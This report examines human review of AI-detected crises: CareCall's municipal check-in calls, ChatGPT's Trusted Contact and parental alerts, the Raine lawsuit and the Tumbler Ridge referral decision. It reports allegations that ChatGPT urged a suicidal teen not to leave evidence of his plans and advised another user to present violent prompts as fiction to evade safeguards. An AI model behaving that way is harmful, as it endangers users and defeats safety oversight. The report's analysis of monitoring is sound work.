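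The customer, usually a municipality, chooses who gets calls. It also sets when and how often CareCall phones them, and how often it tries again if nobody answers, according to Naver Cloud's *CLOVA CareCall glossary*. Most municipalities that adopted CareCall early chose older people. Seoul chose people in their forties to sixties, the age group with the largest share of the city's solitary deaths.

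A district in Busan was the first to use CareCall, starting in November 2021. By August 2024, the service had 30,000 users, twice as many as a year earlier, in 128 cities, counties and districts (Asia Business Daily, *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*). It has since spread to Izumo in Japan. In November 2026, *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다* (유, 2026) reported that Naver was extending the service from municipalities to private health care and had given it separate terms of use.

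### The Seoul pilot

Jo and colleagues studied a pilot in Seoul in the summer of 2022. They observed workshops with 14 users and interviewed five of those users, five of the part-time workers who monitored the calls, and ten Naver developers. The reported total of 34 participants apparently includes those five users twice, so the actual number would be 29. Two of the four authors worked for Naver, and Jo was an intern there. The workshops admitted only people who had answered nearly all their calls, which excluded anyone who disliked CareCall enough to stop answering.

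Many of the users were lonely and liked having someone ask how they had slept. Some found the AI easier to talk to than a person. One felt sorry for a health officer who had to make check-up calls at the weekend, but didn't feel that way about a machine. Others got bored because CareCall didn't retain anything from earlier calls, so it kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk.

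CareCall could also be hurtful. One developer recalled it telling a user to stay healthy so as not to burden the family, which would be dangerous to say to the divorced woman.

Some of this is out of date, since Naver added long-term memory to CareCall in September 2022. In a second study, from 2024, Jo and other colleagues analysed 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users. They found that people disclosed more about their health when CareCall remembered earlier calls, though chronic illness and worries about privacy still caused difficulties. Naver also reports that users became more open, and puts the memory's accuracy at about 97 per cent.

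### One worrying call

Suppose a 58-year-old man in the Seoul pilot tells CareCall on a Tuesday that he feels dizzy and hasn't eaten since Sunday. CareCall asks whether he has seen a doctor, and the call soon ends. The dashboard shows a negative rating for meals and an alert for dizziness.

One of the part-time workers listens to the recording, tells her team and phones him. She can ask questions that CareCall did not, such as whether he has any food in the flat. If she is still concerned, she writes a report to the officials responsible for his social care, but she can't send anyone herself. One worker told Jo and colleagues that when users asked for lunch deliveries, staff could only sympathise and pass the request on, because "We don't have any power to connect to such social services".

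In many other municipalities, the person at the dashboard is a welfare officer who can arrange the lunches or visit in person. According to Asia Business Daily, a welfare officer in Suncheon noticed signs of illness in what someone said during a CareCall conversation, quickly decided to go to the home, and saved the patient, who had cirrhosis and needed emergency care.

A suicidal remark may be harder to catch. Jo and colleagues' example alerts were all for physical symptoms, and none of the five ratings covered mood. Naver now says CareCall also checks people's emotional state, and municipalities have reported finding users at risk of suicide through it. It is unclear how often the software detected the risk and how often a worker heard it in a recording.

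### Nights and weekends

CareCall has a clear advantage over Grow Therapy's Coach and the chatbot the divorced woman used at half past one because it starts the conversation. A municipality can schedule calls for weekday mornings, when staff can respond to the answers. But Seoul's monitoring staff worked only 16 hours a week, so even a daytime alert might have had to wait until the next shift.

If someone who receives CareCall's calls collapses, the service will not detect it until the next call, which could be a week later, and the person may not answer. CareCall is meant to prevent lonely deaths, so several unanswered calls in a row could be its most important warning. Municipalities should decide in advance who goes to the flat and how soon. No national rule on this for CareCall seems to be public.

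Many users in Seoul wanted CareCall to detect emergencies and call an ambulance. The developers didn't trust the detection enough to promise that, and feared missing even one case after signing a contract. One developer said they had decided that "our product is NOT for actively sending help in emergency situations". More recently, Naver has said that CareCall can detect signs of a crisis and immediately connect the person with local welfare agencies or medical services. The technology may have improved a good deal since 2022, but connecting someone to a welfare office on a Saturday night helps little unless staff are there to respond.

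Other services try to cover these hours. On the island of Jeju, smart speakers recognise phrases such as "save me" and quickly connect the person to 119, the emergency number (Smart City Korea, 2024). Busan Metropolitan City (2026) is expanding a scheme to 750 households in which sensors track sleep and daily activity around the clock, while welfare professionals still phone once a week. But on an advice line for lonely people in Nara, Japan, the human specialists worked only from nine to five during a four-month trial, although the chatbot answered at any hour (Nara City's *高齢者を対象としたAI相談事業 実証実験報告* (2026)).

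### Whether CareCall saves work

Seoul hired 14 part-time workers to follow 301 people. Two calls a week of two and a half minutes each would produce about 25 hours of recordings a week. The workers had a combined 224 hours a week, or 45 minutes for each user. They could have listened to every call, as the Therabot team read every message, and still had most of their time left for phoning people. One worker thought a call from a person could easily last half an hour. At that length, phoning everyone twice a week would have taken about 300 hours a week.

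Izumo plans on a far smaller staff. In *AIを活用した高齢者の見守り電話サービス*, a government competition entry published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, Naver's Japanese subsidiary says that phoning 10,000 people takes 100 staff without CareCall and five with it. Five people working 40 hours a week would have 1.2 minutes a week for each user, about half the length of one call. They would have to trust the dashboard and listen only to the calls it marked, so they would be supervising the system ("on the loop") rather than checking each call themselves ("in the loop").

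The software's error rate then matters a great deal. The only published rate seems to be for a simpler system that phoned people exposed to COVID-19 and asked yes-or-no questions about their symptoms. *CareCall* (2020) reports 0.9 per cent false positives and a single false negative. At that false-positive rate, weekly calls to 10,000 people would produce about 90 false alarms a week, or 18 for each of the five workers, who could probably handle them. But free conversation is harder to classify than a yes or no. A man with a chronic illness might mention the same dizziness every week, and staff might stop phoning him about it.

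The calls also create demand for help. Users asked CareCall for someone to go with them to the doctor, money for treatment, and repairs to a fridge. The developers worried about adding such requests to the work of officials whose job was only to check that people were all right. Bucheon, a city near Seoul, used AI calls to tell residents about welfare programmes, and applications rose sharply, according to Smart City Korea (2026), which does not name the system. The rise is good if the applicants were entitled to help, but it also means more applications to process.

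A Yonsei University study published by Naver (2026) suggests that CareCall saves little staff time. The researchers surveyed institutions that use CareCall and estimated its social value there at 14.4 billion won, about $10 million. Administrative savings came to only about 200 million won, two-thirds of it from delivering official notices automatically. The time saved on phoning people was worth 15.5 million won. At the study's hourly wage, that is about 870 hours across all the institutions, less than half of one employee's working year.

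More than three-quarters of the total came from preventing suicides and lonely deaths. This part is hard to believe because most people at risk do not die, even without a phone call, yet the researchers counted the full cost of a death as avoided each time an institution reported that CareCall had revealed such a risk. One middle-aged person at risk of suicide therefore added 444 million won, over 28 times the value of all the phone time saved.

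The study also compared regions using public data up to 2023. Lonely deaths rose 44 per cent less in places with CareCall, but the comparison covers only four provinces or large cities, two with CareCall and two without. In 43 districts with CareCall, emergency room visits by people over 60 fell by 9 per cent relative to similar districts. Only about 15,000 people nationwide used CareCall in August 2023, which is too few to explain a fall of that size among everyone over 60 in those districts. The better case for CareCall is that it checks on people whom nobody else would have phoned that week.

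### Who answers for a missed sign

Suppose the man's dizziness came from a stroke, nobody followed up the alert, and he died. Neither a contract between Naver and a municipality nor an official report on a missed warning seems to be public, so it is uncertain how they have divided the liability.

General Korean law gives part of the answer. Under the State Compensation Act, a local government must usually compensate people for harm caused by an official's negligent and unlawful conduct. It can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The Act also covers private individuals who carry out public duties, possibly including Seoul's part-time workers. The family could therefore sue a public body that is able to pay, and an ordinary mistake would be unlikely to ruin the worker financially.

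She could still lose her job or be blamed in the press. Whether she would deserve it depends on staffing. If she had 45 minutes a week for each person and left an alert for dizziness unopened for days, she would have little excuse. If she had only 1.2 minutes, most of the responsibility would belong to the managers who decided that five workers were enough, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

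Naver's share of the responsibility would be largest if the software had missed the sign. If it had rated the man's meals as positive and raised no alert, even a worker with time to play the recording would have had no reason to. Naver could reply that it sells a check-in service and leaves the care to the municipality. That defence is weaker now that the company advertises immediate connections to help than it was when its developers refused to promise emergency detection. The municipality would also have to explain why it relied on the ratings without knowing how often they were wrong.

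Local governments are well placed to get that information. Green's proposal for public justification could work here, because a Korean district has a council, voters and a contract to renew. Before renewing, the district could have staff listen to a random sample of calls that raised no alert, then publish the number of missed signs and its usual response times. A private company that bought CareCall would face less public pressure and might have no welfare officers to send.

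### What a welfare worker knows that a remote reviewer doesn't

The officials who recommended people for the Seoul pilot were already providing them with social care, so somebody in local government knew each person's address and circumstances before the first AI call. Most participants were also getting regular check-up calls from public officers, and CareCall added to those. By contrast, a company reviewer reading a stranger's messages has only the words to judge by, and may have nobody to send if they look serious.

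Knowing the user also makes a call easier to interpret, because the same remark about a bad night could be routine from one person and alarming from another. The part-time workers had known their users for only two months, but they had learned whom to worry about. They were fairly relaxed about people with jobs and friends, and listened more closely to those who spent most of the day in bed.

The relationship has drawbacks too. One user found officials' calls perfunctory and preferred the AI. About 87 per cent of the Seoul participants received basic livelihood benefits, so they depended heavily on the same local government that was hearing about their private lives. A man who has earned some cash or has a partner staying with him might reasonably not mention it on a recorded line. He agreed to the calls, but he may have found it awkward to refuse a service his welfare officer recommended.

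The larger danger is that AI calls gradually replace the visits through which officials get to know people. Jo and colleagues argue that such technology should add to human contact. But the Yonsei study counts fewer home visits as a benefit, worth about 15 million won in time and travel. If a welfare officer stops visiting because the dashboard looks fine, after a year or two the officer will know little more about the man than a remote reviewer would.

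## ChatGPT's reviewers, parents and Trusted Contacts

A Korean welfare officer can hear what a man said on the phone and also knows who he is. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, splits this knowledge between two people. When its software detects that a user may be suicidal, a reviewer who has never met the user can read the conversation. If the reviewer is worried, a relative or friend of the user receives a short warning but can't read the conversation.

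Parents of teenagers have been able to receive these warnings since September 2025. Since May 2026, an adult user has been able to choose a Trusted Contact to receive them.

### From a message to a notice

Suppose the divorced woman wants her sister to be her Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the steps. In the settings, she enters her sister's email address and, preferably, a phone number. Her sister gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays off until she does, and either of them can end the arrangement later. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and each account can have only one. The feature isn't available in shared workspaces, such as those that businesses and universities buy.

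At half past one, the woman writes that her children would manage better without her. If the monitoring software flags this as a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister. It also encourages her to contact her sister and suggests ways to begin. A member of a small, specially trained team then reviews the conversation. OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewer agrees that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends her sister a brief notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

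The notice gives the woman's name, the general reason for the warning and a link to advice on difficult conversations. It leaves out everything she wrote, so her sister can't tell whether the woman described a plan or made one bleak remark. OpenAI's sample notice doesn't say when the conversation took place, except that it was recent.

Telling the user first is honest and may prompt her to call her sister before the notice arrives, but it also warns a user who doesn't want to be stopped. The user can remove her sister as her Trusted Contact in the settings at any time, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its description whether removing her during the review would prevent the notice.

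The woman's message might not reach a reviewer. OpenAI's announcement in May referred to self-harm, while the help page now refers only to suicide, and she mentioned neither. She also said soon afterwards that it had only been a bad day. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of risk, but a sign that changes the chatbot's reply may not be strong enough to prompt human review.

A fifteen-year-old could not choose her sister as a Trusted Contact. When the software detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, alerts go to a parent or guardian whose account is linked to the teenager's. Two other companies' early tools for parents gave general information rather than warnings. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that listed how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they had written. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would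 let parents see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI characters. A parent could learn from either tool that a child was relying heavily on a chatbot, but probably not that the child was in immediate danger.

OpenAI's notices cover only accounts that someone has enrolled or linked beforehand. Other users still see crisis-line numbers and encouragement to seek help, but OpenAI has nobody to notify. (It said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, though it might refer threats to other people.)

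### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI apparently had no comparable review for suicide risk when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI was negligent, and they want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

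The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, set out the allegations about monitoring in their *First Amended Complaint*. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50 per cent and 23 with a score above 90 per cent. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

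According to the complaint, OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged messages for human review, but its systems never stopped a conversation with Adam. The family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true, but the one about human review fits what the company published. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others. For users who might harm themselves, it described only what the chatbot would do, such as giving a crisis line's number.

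In Adam's case, a slow review might have been enough. In March he allegedly sent ChatGPT photographs of injuries from suicide attempts. A reviewer who took a day to look at them would still have had weeks to warn his parents. They learned about the conversations only by searching his devices after he died. He had also written that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and the complaint quotes ChatGPT urging him not to leave it out.

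Another problem is that a system that scores each message separately can miss the most dangerous one, even after months of warnings. In his final conversation, hours before he died, Adam sent a photograph of what he was about to use, and OpenAI's software allegedly gave it a self-harm score of 0 per cent. A person who had read the earlier messages would almost certainly have understood the photograph.

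But reading Adam's conversations with ChatGPT would have taken a long time. According to the complaint, they were exchanging more than 650 messages a day by the end. At ten seconds a message, one day's messages would take about 108 minutes to read, nearly twice the hour OpenAI now targets for a whole review. To finish in an hour, a reviewer would need software to choose the important parts, and might then miss whatever the software missed.

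OpenAI has since worked on risk that builds up slowly. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In internal tests on difficult suicide and self-harm cases, the changes improved safe responses by 50 per cent within long conversations and by 39 per cent across separate ones. These tests measured the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether the alerts to reviewers became more accurate, which would matter to a parent waiting for a warning.

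### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

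OpenAI also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The figure of 100 reminders may help OpenAI on the question of what caused the death. It helps the company less on the question of oversight, because it means that ChatGPT repeatedly detected danger while no person at OpenAI acted. It also suggests that telling a suicidal teenager to seek help is a weak substitute for telling an adult. But if Adam did reach out to people he trusted, notifying a parent might not have been enough either, since a notice protects the child only if the parent knows how to respond.

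OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company as saying that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing". The argument is morally poor, because a person in a suicidal crisis is badly placed to comply with terms of use. It may also be legally weak, because American courts generally expect manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT.

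In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the coordinated cases. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

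In the latest procedural step to become public, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers on 4 August 2026 (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The Raines may wait years for a jury to decide whether OpenAI should have acted on the flags.

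The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Raines' lawsuit and the publicity around it sped up OpenAI's work on the alerts, some of which had probably already begun. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it would soon introduce parental controls and was considering letting ChatGPT contact someone chosen by the user in severe cases. It said it had planned to publish more later, but recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to do so immediately. A week later it previewed its plans for the next 120 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It introduced parental controls that month and Trusted Contact in May 2026.

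### How many reviewers full coverage would need

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

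OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them would have shown these signs each week.

The estimate is uncertain because the behaviour is rare. OpenAI acknowledges that even an accurate detector of rare behaviour may raise more false alarms than true ones, as with SHIELD's warnings.

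The same arithmetic determines the reviewers' workload. As an illustration, not a description of OpenAI's system, suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week and 0.15 per cent of them are at risk. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- The detector flags 1.14 million of the 1.2 million people at risk and misses 60,000.
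- It also flags about 800,000 of the 798.8 million people who are not at risk.
- The reviewers therefore receive about 1.9 million flags, of which some 59 per cent are correct.
- At ten minutes a flag, they need about 323,000 hours a week, or roughly 8,100 people working 40 hours each.

The result depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong about people who are not at risk.

| Share of people not at risk whom the detector flags | Flags a week | Share of flags that are correct | Full-time reviewers |
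|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2 million | 93% | 5,100 |
| 0.1% | 1.9 million | 59% | 8,100 |
| 1% | 9.1 million | 12% | 38,000 |

Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of users who were not at risk, seven out of eight of its flags would be mistakes. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce these false alarms, but the detector would miss more people who were at risk.

OpenAI can manage with a small team because it covers only users who have a Trusted Contact or a linked parent. If one user in a hundred had one, the same detector would produce about 19,400 flags a week, enough work for 81 full-time reviewers. About 19 of them would have to be on duty at any time, and more at the hours when people are most often in distress. The number of flags per user may well be lower, because a "serious safety concern" is probably a narrower category than the one OpenAI counted. But people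 who enrol because they have been suicidal before would produce more flags than average.

So a company of OpenAI's size can afford the reviewers needed to offer this service to the people who sign up. Extending it to every user would take thousands of reviewers, and the company would still have nobody to notify for most of the people the reviewers were worried about.

### What the reviewer owes and what the contact owes

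The reviewer reads about other people's crises as a job. She has had training, can see at least part of the conversation and has a supervisor who can check her decisions. OpenAI has not published what the training covers or whether any reviewers are clinicians. In the process OpenAI describes, she decides only whether ChatGPT sends the notice, and she doesn't phone the user or join the conversation.

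Her duty is therefore to read carefully and reach a judgement promptly. Even clinicians would sometimes disagree about whether a user is in danger. When OpenAI asked experts to assess ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Assessing danger is a different task, but there is little reason to expect it to be easier.

If a careless reviewer dismissed a clear warning and the user died, the family would probably sue OpenAI rather than the reviewer. Under general principles of American negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly, especially if that person relied on the protection. OpenAI could reply that it tells users not to rely on Trusted Contact alone and that the feature is not an emergency service. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these points. A company might take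 on more legal risk by reviewing some conversations badly than by reviewing none. That would be slightly perverse, and it is one reason to judge companies by the suicides they could reasonably have helped to prevent and not only by their promises.

The sister is in a different position because, although she has agreed to be available, she has no training and hasn't seen the conversation. The sample notice reads, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe", and suggests calling the emergency services or a crisis line if she fears immediate danger. American law generally does not require adults to rescue their friends or siblings, and the notice is plainly not meant to create such a duty. Some other countries, including France and Germany, can punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could easily have done so.

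Parents already have a legal duty to care for their children. A parent who read a warning that a child might be suicidal and did nothing could, in a serious case, be guilty of neglect. But the notice doesn't help the parent judge the danger any more than it helps the sister.

The notice's reassurance is humane and probably sensible, since fewer people would accept the role if it came with a threat of blame. But it can't do much to stop people blaming themselves. If the reviewer finishes at 2:20 a.m. and the sister opens the message at seven, most of the delay will have come after the review, for which OpenAI allows an hour. She could then become a moral crumple zone within her own family, even though nobody could expect her to read a message while asleep. A phone call that rang until she answered would reach her sooner than any of the four kinds of message OpenAI sends.

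### Unsafe homes, false alarms and people with nobody to name

Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, which matters most when the contact is part of the problem. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent hits him, or because he is gay and afraid of what his parents will do if they find out. A notice wouldn't reveal either fact, but the parent would learn that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT and might then demand to read his phone.

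An adult can avoid this by choosing someone else, unless a controlling partner insists on being the contact. Each account can have only one contact, so the user couldn't quietly add a friend as well. Teenagers have less choice. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring whether teenagers could name an emergency contact with their parents' oversight, but its help page still directs users under the age limit to parental controls.

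A reviewer might sometimes learn from the conversation that the person who would be notified is dangerous. OpenAI's descriptions of Trusted Contact include no exception for this. It would be reasonable to let the reviewer withhold the notice and have ChatGPT offer other help, but the reviewer would be making a difficult decision based on one person's account.

False alarms do less damage, but there could be many. In the example with one user in a hundred enrolled, the detector would wrongly flag about 8,000 people a week. If the reviewers dismissed nine in ten of these, about 800 contacts would still get a frightening message about someone who was not at risk, perhaps a novelist working on a death scene. The contact can't read the conversation to check. If the woman tells her sister on the phone that it was nothing, her sister has to decide whether to believe her, and may not call at all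 after a second false alarm.

Grow Therapy's alerts avoid some of this by showing the therapist the flagged message. OpenAI could let users decide in advance how much their contact would see. Some users would agree to share a sentence or two from the conversation, or at least the fact that they had described a plan.

Other users have no one to name, or nobody they would be willing to tell. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. The divorced woman wrote almost exactly this, and the same belief could stop her from naming her sister. Lockman doubts that a chatbot can help people past this belief, or work out with them whom to choose, as a trained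 clinician would.

People who have close relationships may not confide in them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide before Trusted Contacts existed. She could have named several people, but someone who has kept a secret from all of them might well not sign up for a service that could reveal it.

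Isolated people who have nobody to name need a contact from somewhere else. In the Seoul pilot of CareCall, the city provided one by hiring workers to follow up the calls. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. This might eventually help users who have nobody, but it would be a much larger undertaking than texting a relative.

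### Uptake and results

OpenAI has published almost no evidence about how well the alerts are working. A spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. In February 2026, OpenAI described families' engagement with parental controls as encouraging, also without figures. The company has not reported how many notices it has sent, how many flags its reviewers dismiss, how often they meet the one-hour target or whether a notice has made anyone safer.

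NPR's reporters had trouble finding Trusted Contact. A producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked about it by name, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only after a second reporter insisted. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on that. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, but that person must then choose a contact, send an invitation and wait for a reply during a crisis.

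Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before they are in an emergency. OpenAI could easily do this, since the app already asks new users to pick a voice.

There is some evidence that people want trusted contacts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They said it would help to set up a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The participants already belonged to peer support groups, so they were probably more willing than most to involve other people. Whiteside also tried OpenAI's version and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset.

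Officials have begun to challenge the parental controls too. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, reads in full, "Not so." Its footnote cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

OpenAI could answer some of the open questions without publishing any conversations. Every few months, it could release the number of enrolled accounts, flags and notices, along with the median time from flag to notice. As with CareCall, it could check random samples of dismissed and unflagged conversations for missed signs. A week after each notice, it could ask the contact when they saw it and whether they reached the person.

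## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision not to call the police

OpenAI's Trusted Contacts feature is for users who may hurt themselves. If a user seems likely to hurt someone else, the company can refer the account to the police. In June 2025 it considered referring the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, but decided against it. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge.

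People at OpenAI reviewed the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, and some of them reportedly wanted to call the police. In Adam Raine's case, by contrast, software allegedly raised hundreds of flags and no one at OpenAI acted on them.

### From the flag to the shooting

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged her posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

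The newspaper's account of the debate came from unnamed people, though OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. A dozen employees joined the debate, but a different number may have read the conversations. Fortune (2026) summarised the same report as saying that the dozen employees themselves decided against a referral, which would make different people responsible. The lawsuits follow the newspaper's version.

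Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban for violence missed it. One lawsuit, described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, alleges that ChatGPT then advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. According to the complaint, ChatGPT last messaged her on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

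That day she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). At least 25 other people were hurt. After OpenAI learned of the shooting, it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. OpenAI found the second account only once her name was public.

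The police had already gone to the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They didn't know about her chats, and OpenAI, which had the chats, probably didn't know about the police visits. The main value of a referral would have been to combine the chats with what the police already knew.

It is uncertain whether calling the police would have saved anyone. British Columbia's government claims that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". Officers who had read the chats might have kept guns out of the house for longer, or they might have made another visit that changed nothing.

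### The test of "credible and imminent" harm

OpenAI told the newspaper that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that in June the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

A threat is credible if the user seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence is likely to happen soon. The letter says the newer criteria allow for users who never discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence", which suggests that reviewers had been looking for these details. A conversation with none of them would almost always fail the old test. If the user names no target, a reviewer can't easily tell a plan from a story. If she doesn't mention a weapon, it is hard to judge whether she could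 do what she describes, and if she gives no date, the violence doesn't look imminent.

There are good reasons for a strict test. People write thrillers and vent about their bosses, and the police can do little with a report that somebody described a shooting. Similarly, American law on stored communications lets a provider give the police a customer's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it.

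Imminence is a poor standard for deciding whether to call the police about a chat, because a reviewer can apply it correctly and still do nothing during the months when it would be easiest to help. The shooting came almost eight months after the flag, so the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June.

The reviewer also can't ask the user questions, as far as OpenAI has described the job. A therapist who hears a violent fantasy can ask whether the patient owns a gun. If a chat lacks details of a plan, the user may not have had one, or may not have been asked about it.

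### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote two days after meeting four Canadian ministers, who had come away "disappointed", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The letter said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that an account could qualify for referral without a stated target, means or timing, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of its software's thresholds, and referrals to local sources of help.

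O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the banned account to the police "if it were discovered today". O'Leary was conceding that the old test was too strict, but not that anyone had misapplied it.

The letter says the new criteria were introduced "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI when, and got no answer. Several months before 26 February would almost certainly be before the shooting, in which case OpenAI had already adopted criteria that the banned account would have met. The letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review would have been small and sensible, since OpenAI already considered these users dangerous enough to ban.

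The new test is also vaguer, because a reviewer now has to recognise a potential risk of imminent violence from a conversation that may not mention a target, method or time. The letter doesn't explain how reviewers should do this or who makes the final decision. It promises "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but gives neither the number of referrals nor a date for publishing it.

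A count of OpenAI's referrals to the police would be of limited use on its own. A hundred referrals could have prevented a hundred attacks, or frightened a hundred people who posed no threat, such as novelists. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to learn from the police what they found, and publish that along with the count.

### Who decided, and who has answered for it

OpenAI says its human reviewers can refer dangerous users to the police, but in June 2025 their superiors seem to have made the decision. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, alleges in his lawsuit that the company's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral and that the recommendation was rejected twice. British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British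 Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI denies that Altman was involved. It also denies Stacey's allegation that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision. No court has ruled on any of this.

If the allegations are true, the investigators could see and judge the conversations but had to leave any action to people who may have read little of them. O'Leary's letter attributes the decision to "OpenAI" without naming anyone. A therapist who made the same choice might have to justify it to a licensing board, but deciding whether a chatbot company calls the police doesn't require a licence.

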